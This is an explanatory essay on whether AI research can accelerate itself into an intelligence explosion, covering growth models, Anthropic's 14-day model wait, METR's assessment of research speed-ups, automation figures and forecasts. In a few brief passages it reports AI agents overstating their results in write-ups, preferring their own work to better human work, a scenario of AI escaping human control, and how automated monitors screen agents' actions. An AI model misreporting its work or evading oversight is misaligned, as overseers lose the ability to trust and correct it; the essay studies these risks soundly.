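In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that does get short enough. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on. Since

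$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4,$$

they complete infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the loop can reach a singularity even if the speed doesn't double every time. If machines of the *n*th generation are *n*² times as fast as the first, it reaches one after about 3.3 years, but if they are only *n* times as fast, it never does.

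Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, however fast the AIs think, because they have to make and test the new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. Every later one takes a month.

| Months since the start | Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 1 | 2 |
| 36 | 2 | 4 |
| 42 | 3 | 8 |
| 45 | 4 | 16 |
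| 46.5 | 5 | 32 |
| 47.5 | 6 | 64 |
| 52.5 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 58.5 | 17 | 131,072 |

The floor removes the singularity. At month 48, when Solomonoff's AIs would have become infinitely fast, AIs subject to the floor are only 64 times as fast as at the start. But growth without a singularity can still be extremely abrupt. The twelve doublings after the fifth take just one year and multiply the AIs' speed by 4,096.

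Ord treats Solomonoff's loop as a toy model, partly because doubling the speed of chips has required more and more researchers and money. Even a month is far too short to develop a new generation of chips. He also mentions a software version that Eth and Davidson considered, in which each AI makes the next one slightly faster to train. Nobody expects these improvements to continue forever, so training time would eventually reach a minimum too.

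### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a floor and each generation still improves capability by a constant percentage, he expects growth to go through several phases. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the percentage growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once AI does everything and generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Eventually it slows and levels off below some ceiling.

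In an invented example, each turn of the self-improvement loop raises capability by 20%. The first turn takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Capability grows by 20% in the first year. Turns reach the one-month minimum after about nine years and 24 turns, and from then on capability grows about ninefold a year. With a minimum of two months, it would eventually grow only threefold a year.

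The last phase resembles the way a population stops growing when it runs out of room. A standard equation for this is

$$\dot{A} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K},$$

where *K* is the ceiling. When capability is 1% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 99% of what it would be without one. At half the ceiling, it is 50%. The early part of the curve therefore gives little sign that a ceiling exists.

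Several things could limit how intelligent a self-improving AI becomes. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible design that falls far short of what physics allows. Some skills, especially those that people can't put into words, may have no training data. The first AI could have flaws that its successors never overcome, or later systems could become too complex to keep improving. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well before it reached the limits of intelligence, and two explosions might end at different levels.

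A ceiling on growth doesn't necessarily make the rise less dramatic, because much of the growth in an equation with a singularity happens shortly before the equation breaks down.

It would also be hard to tell from early measurements which kind of growth was under way. Ord imagines that some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. Under economists' usual power-law model, these figures would suggest a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth is super-exponential but never reaches a singularity. The measure would still increase about 310-fold in a year.

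In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion. But he thinks AI could still speed up research enough to be dangerous. If AI simply made research ten times faster from the beginning, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### What goes up when intelligence explodes

All these curves require a number for capability, and researchers have no agreed way to assign one. They disagree about what intelligence is. Chollet, for example, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system with many skills could still have little intelligence. Even if they agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide how much more intelligent each was than the one ranked below it.

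Chess ratings show why this second problem matters. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means odds of about 100 to 1. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. The roughly linear gains in chess that Thorstad cited look much less modest on the odds scale.

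Whether growth is super-exponential can also depend on the scale. If a measure *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*, it grows super-exponentially, but its logarithm grows only exponentially. Taking the logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, because if a measure passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Researchers can therefore use either one to detect singular growth.

But some measures can become infinite without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. Engineers often use the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9% it fails about once in 1,000, and at 100% it never fails, so the measure is infinite. That last improvement was a tenth of a percentage point, and the system may still be unable to do harder tasks.

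Ord thinks this applies to METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. It estimates the length of task an AI can complete 50% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's tasks take people up to 16 hours, so the test can't reliably measure longer horizons. Even if it included tasks of every length, an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in the test. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

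The efficiency measure in most models of the automated laboratory has a similar problem. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but it might not help much with tasks whose results no program can grade. So the laboratory could reach the singularity in its equation while people were still better at some things.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring AI's effects outside the laboratory. One of her measures is how many years of progress in physical technology the world makes in a calendar year, counted at the old human pace. This is much closer to what people want to know about a takeoff, but it could rise too late to serve as a warning.

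### How long one turn takes

Ord estimates that generation times range from seconds to decades, depending on what the AI is improving. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, finding a better way to pretrain models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also finds the shortest delays in software, where developers have to train new models, and the longest in chip production, where they have to wait for new factories.

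An AI's fastest ways of improving itself may not determine how fast it improves overall. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine might rewrite its own tools every few seconds, but to improve much further it would need new underlying models, which take longer to produce.

The range is too wide to show how short the loop is at leading companies, let alone how short it could become. Ord suggests requiring these companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

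### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A company can also lengthen the loop on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with this. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for AI legislation. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, one after another, without people intervening or understanding the process. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. He recommends that the law set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could lengthen. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, though he said the company might extend it, according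 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The waiting period makes each turn take longer but doesn't reduce the gain from it. It works more like the delayed neutrons that made Fermi's reactor manageable than like "a control rod", which is Amodei's comparison. In a nuclear reactor, a control rod absorbs neutrons and so reduces how many new ones each neutron produces.

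If every new model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, at most 26 turns would fit into a year. That would rule out singular growth through this loop, but not abrupt growth. If each turn doubled capability and training took no time, 26 turns would multiply capability about 67 million times. A 60-day wait would allow six turns and a 64-fold increase, and a 90-day wait four turns and a 16-fold increase. Real training takes time, so these figures are extreme, but they show how much a longer wait could matter if AI made everything else very fast.

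The wait is also less strict than this, because the company can keep doing research with its previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect with a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's own estimates are in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Estimate | Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
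| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he assumes that the company keeps waiting throughout the takeoff. He also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence.

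Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gets a longer delay from a simpler calculation. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control and makes no progress during the 14-day wait at each generation, the total delay is 84 days. He considers even this hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop instead.

The same day, Anthropic also said it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this one-off delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

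A waiting period matters more when the rest of the turn is shorter. If the rest takes four months, a 14-day wait makes the turn about 12% longer. If AI cut the rest to two weeks, the same wait would double the length of the turn.

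## How much of AI research people still do in 2026

People at the leading AI companies still take part in the improvement loop, but AI does far more of the work than it did a year ago. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. How much this speeds up progress is less clear, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given different answers.

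### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

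The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of new models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on which models are compared and on how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

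Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Unreleased models affected this judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, and then returned to its old pace. The scores of later internal models make that much harder to believe. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

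METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Combined with the estimate of 1.9, this would mean that AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate, so AI makes its progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

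Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and did. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had turned down a job offer that Anthropic made during talks with METR. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

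Even if the figure of 1.9 were exact, it would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a one-off gain from a new tool would look much the same after a single year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is significant, but the detailed evidence on bottlenecks is redacted.

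The figure is also for a company where many people still work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Benchmark tasks have clear answers, so scores on them don't show how much better the models have become at deciding what to research.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

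Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as fast.

Her reasoning starts from the fact that progress comes from training compute as well as better software. Let *c* be the growth rate of training compute and *s* the growth rate of software efficiency. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, the new rate of software progress, *s*′, has to satisfy

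$$c + s' = 2(c+s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s'}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}.$$

Software research has to go 2.5 times as fast if software used to provide two thirds of the progress, and three times as fast if it provided half. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs an ever larger speed-up just to keep its new pace. Cotra guesses that this speed-up now has to be around 10-fold.

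A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that each researcher gets ten days of work done for every day that passes outside, as if they also talked, read and thought ten times faster. This is a much larger gain than having ten times as many employees. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treats the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

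The estimate depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for 70%, Cotra's range of 2 to 3 would require only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. If experiments were a strict limit, no amount of labour would be enough. So if AI caused most of the doubling, this would be some evidence against a strict limit, unless research compute also grew faster than before.

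Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. As Brinsa recounts, the private version of the same report put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has since passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said only that it "may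 imminently meet" it.

### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One of its new models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and investment in the organisation.

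According to the same report, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, a figure that both sides of the debate now use. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, explains how the company counted. By September, AI completed 91.3% of the changes, but only 11.9% of the requests to add code to the shared codebase counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

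The 88% therefore shows how often people and AI interacted, not how much of the work people did. If an AI wrote every line of a program and an engineer corrected it three times, that program would fall within the 88%. In the remaining 12%, a person may still have chosen the task, written the first instruction and decided what to do with the result. Researchers would need a record of the time spent on each change to tell how much people slowed the AI down, or how much worse the code would have been without them.

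Seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 release, the company sounded more enthusiastic. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he did not say the loop runs on its own, and he insisted that people would keep overseeing it.

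These accounts may be compatible. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release models more often without its best one improving faster. AI may also have become essential for keeping up the old pace. If new ideas get harder to find each year, a laboratory could get more and more help from AI and still progress at a constant rate. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the steady index is better evidence about the speed of progress.

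It is less clear why Anthropic's index would bend upwards and Google DeepMind's would not. The companies may use AI differently, or one of the indexes may be misleading. Anthropic adds many internal benchmarks to a public index, and Google DeepMind uses its own index, so comparing them doesn't show which laboratory is improving faster.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure

Companies often announce how much of their code AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, with people reviewing the code. Tom's Hardware reported in June that AI writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's shared codebase. The choice of measure matters a lot, since Anthropic's broader estimate, also covered in Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), is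 that Claude leads 26% of research and development.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that has also published its own ratings of how far current AI automates each of more than sixty AI research tasks.

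| Company | Figure | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 75% | New code generated by AI | The Decoder |
| Google DeepMind | 91.3% | Code changes completed by AI | 虎嗅网 |
| Google DeepMind | 11.9% | Requests to add code with fewer than three rounds of human instructions | 虎嗅网 |
| Anthropic | Over 80% | Code in the shared codebase written by Claude | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Over 90% | Research and development in which Claude at least collaborates | IT之家 |
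| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development that Claude leads under supervision | IT之家 |
| Anthropic | None | Research and development that Claude does fully autonomously | IT之家 |

None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research. An engineer who lets AI write a whole program saves no time if checking it takes as long as writing it would have. While AI's share of new code at Google tripled, Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its models. The 26% figure is more informative because it includes work other than coding. However, Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it, and the sample may be missing decisions that nobody wrote down.

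The amount of code is also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and every result needs fixed amounts of code and other work, then by Amdahl's law faster coding can at most double the number of results, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that people are using code in place of something else, for instance by trying ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa still found that researchers' output must have more than doubled under all the standard economic models he considered.

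This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and other people at METR disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's post said that easier coding let people test more product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before. If the same is true of research, the extra code mostly adds failed experiments, which can still be useful, but eight times as much code would not be eight times as useful.

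Asking people how much faster AI makes them has its own problems. In a survey by METR (2026), participants thought AI had made their work about 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but their median estimate of how much faster they worked was threefold. METR (2026) found much smaller effects in an experiment with AI tools from late 2025, where developers from an earlier study finished tasks 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4% faster. Both estimates were compatible with no gain. The experiment probably underestimates the benefit, because it was less likely to include the developers and tasks that gain most from AI. In a May review, METR (2026) also concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse.

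Claims of productivity gains also need a clear definition. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed asking whether the company would be equally happy if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay described this as very unlikely. A gain that large looks less far-fetched by late 2026, since Cotra's tenfold estimate uses much the same definition, but nobody has measured it directly.

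### AI doing research without help

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI models to invent, without human help, a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results.

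Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, even though they already knew of the human method. Such a test is hard to keep going because once a discovery is in a model's training data, the test no longer measures whether the model could have made it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), which Salvaggio cites, avoided this problem because it tested agents on two papers that were still unpublished. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the papers' central questions. They did all the engineering but stuck with failing approaches, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

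*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, argues that ordinary benchmarks miss this weakness because success on their tasks is easy to check. Anthropic gives each new model a task of this kind, which is to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. An agent can time the code after every change, but it has no such measure for an open research question.

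Epoch AI also tested models on its own work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of colleagues. None of the six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious flaw in an automated laboratory that had to review its own research.

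These tests cover too few tasks to show how often agents fail. Companies also have better models than outside testers and can afford to run many more agents on a problem. Still, the failures are similar across three quite different tests, and they occurred in the areas that METR's benchmarks measure least. A model could make researchers several times faster and still be unable to replace them, if it does the engineering in hours but researchers have to decide which projects are worth doing.

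### What people still supply

People still choose most of the research. At Google DeepMind, engineers set the direction, correct the AI over several rounds and sometimes rewrite central parts of the code themselves. Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that when Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, it does most of the work from start to finish, but a person has given it the task. OpenAI's automated "research intern", announced in September, also takes on well-defined work, which somebody has to define.

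People also decide whether the results are any good. This takes less time than doing the work, but the tests of unaided research suggest that AI left alone would do the most damage here. One of METR's interviewees said that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. More experiments produce more results to interpret, so AI can increase the demand for human judgement even as it takes over other work.

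Much of that judgement ends up in the models because companies pay experts to write training tasks and specify what a good answer looks like.

People are ultimately in charge of AI agents, but AI does nearly all of the monitoring. Anthropic's automatic systems analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000 before the agents could carry them out. Other systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

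Finally, people supply the chips and the money. Large training runs need vast amounts of electricity, and companies have to order chips and build data centres years ahead. Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic has decided to do, is one way to raise the money. AI may help design a data centre or write the investment plan, but it doesn't yet own the chips or decide which training run gets them. These inputs matter less to whether software research could run without people for a few months on existing hardware than to whether it could continue for years.

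### Forecasts of full automation

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement would happen by the end of 2028. AI already helps to improve AI, so he presumably meant something much closer to full automation. He based the forecast partly on the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*).

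| Year | Task length for a skilled person | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | About 30 seconds | GPT-3.5 |
| 2023 | 4 minutes | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | 40 minutes | o1 |
| 2025 | About 6 hours | GPT-5.2 |
| 2026 | About 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 |

That is a 1,440-fold increase in about four years, or a doubling every four to five months. If that rate continued, AI would manage tasks of a month or more by 2028. But a month of research differs in more than length from the checkable computer work in METR's test.

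The AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates much closer in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company.

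Cotra goes further in her response to METR's assessment, saying that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The assessment surprised many people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. It makes sense to update on a surprise this large. But several forecasts have now moved because of the same evidence from one company, much of it redacted, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

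Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's 26% that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research may be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. The forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. If the share was 1% in February and keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, the same two numbers put it at about 92% in February 2027. Both curves describe work that Claude leads under supervision. The share it does fully autonomously was zero in August, so there is no growth to extrapolate.

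Sceptics interpret the same numbers as evidence of better tools. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that models have helped to write their successors' code for years, and that attempts to have AI improve AI on its own have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. According to the article in 虎嗅网, AI's self-improvement will probably rise quickly and then level off, because the easy gains come first, training takes months, and open-ended research lacks reliable tests. FutureSearch gives only about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its two thresholds for automated AI research by late 2027. According to the company's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, the model has reached neither threshold.

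The disagreement is mostly about the work that AI can't yet do. If choosing problems and abandoning bad ideas are skills that improve along with everything else, people's remaining share of the work could shrink as quickly as the rest has. If those skills need a kind of feedback that training doesn't provide, AI could take over nearly all the engineering by 2028 and still leave people with the work that limits the pace of research. Repeating tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues would help show which is happening, as would another assessment of Anthropic a year from now. A pace still about twice the old one would suggest a one-off gain from better tools, while a pace three or four times the old one would be much harder to explain that way.

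## Whether faster AI research would amount to a singularity

If AI research ran ten times as fast with no people in it, it would at first produce better models in a few companies' data centres. Von Neumann's singularity meant that human life would no longer continue in its familiar form, so to cause one, those models would also have to change things like medicine, industry, government or war. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats the claim that AI would transform the world as separate from claims about self-improvement and superintelligence. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, but many people who expect superintelligence think it would transform the world very soon after arriving.

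### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could lead to more or better AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, so existing chips do more. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, so the world has more chips. The loops also reinforce one another, since more chips can run more AI researchers.

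The lengths in the table are rough figures for current practice, and AI would probably shorten all of them.

| Loop | What increases | Length of one turn | Could an isolated system run it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Work done per chip | Days to months | Yes, as far as tests on its own computers can guide it |
| Chip technology | Computing power of each new chip | A year to several years | Only the design work |
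| Chip production | Number of chips | Several years | No |

An isolated machine could design a better chip in simulation, but it wouldn't run faster until a factory made the chip and somebody installed it. AIs that controlled robots, mines and factories could in principle run all three loops without people, but they would then amount to an industrial economy, not an isolated machine.

The hardware loops can't meet Ord's condition for singular growth, that the time per turn must shrink rapidly towards zero, because building a factory always takes some time. They matter more for a singularity in the historical sense, because robots that can build chip factories can probably build many other things. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly argues that AI workers would transform the world through three feedback loops, the first of which is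 the intelligence explosion. The article assumes that AI will become capable enough to do such work.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. The argument depends mostly on recent trends continuing past the point where AI does as much research as people, and doesn't require singular growth.

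The human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about 10-fold a year, while the stock of chips available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these let companies run 25 times as much AI each year as the year before. The paper calls this more than 500 times faster than human growth, which is true if you compare the annual percentages (2,400% against 4%). Measured by doubling time, the gap is smaller but still very large, since AI labour doubles about every two and a half months and human research about every 18 years.

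If AI did exactly as much research as people do, and both trends held for another year, total research would be 13 times as large. Human research growing at 4% a year would take a century to increase about 50-fold, while AI labour would grow that much in 15 months. The paper projects that this pace will slow, though. It estimates that over a decade the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs, and that algorithms could become 1,000 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to about fivefold growth a year, compared with at least tenfold now.

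The paper illustrates what such a decade might be like by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

But people wouldn't think or negotiate ten times faster. The paper therefore suggests a second version, in which technology keeps to its real schedule but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is probably the best argument for using the word "singularity" at all. Change can be too fast to foresee or control without growing infinitely, if important decisions come up faster than people can make them.

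The step from research effort to technology is less certain. Thirteen times as many researchers with the same laboratories won't make 13 times as many discoveries. The paper accepts that mathematics and computer science would speed up much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

### Weak links

Economists describe this problem with "weak links" models, in which output depends mostly on the scarcest essential input. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of scientists who use ChatGPT, applies the idea to research. Faster work on some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

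In an invented example, technological progress, *Y*, needs three inputs. *T* is thinking, *P* is physical work in laboratories and factories, and *A* is approval and adoption by the people who will use the result. All three start at 1, and

$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{0.4}{T} + \frac{0.4}{P} + \frac{0.2}{A}}.$$

This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy instead of a research project.

| Thinking | Physical work | Approval and adoption | Progress |
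| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 156 |

A thousand times as much thinking makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, and a million times as much would add almost nothing more. Much faster laboratories and factories help until approval and adoption limit progress. Progress becomes much faster only in the last two rows, where all three inputs improve.

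The result depends heavily on how well one input can replace another. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, at 0.5. With *σ* at 0.8, the same thousandfold increase in thinking would make progress 4.9 times as fast. So a weak-links model gives good reason to expect AI research to advance faster than the rest of the economy, but it doesn't show that the rest would stand still.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

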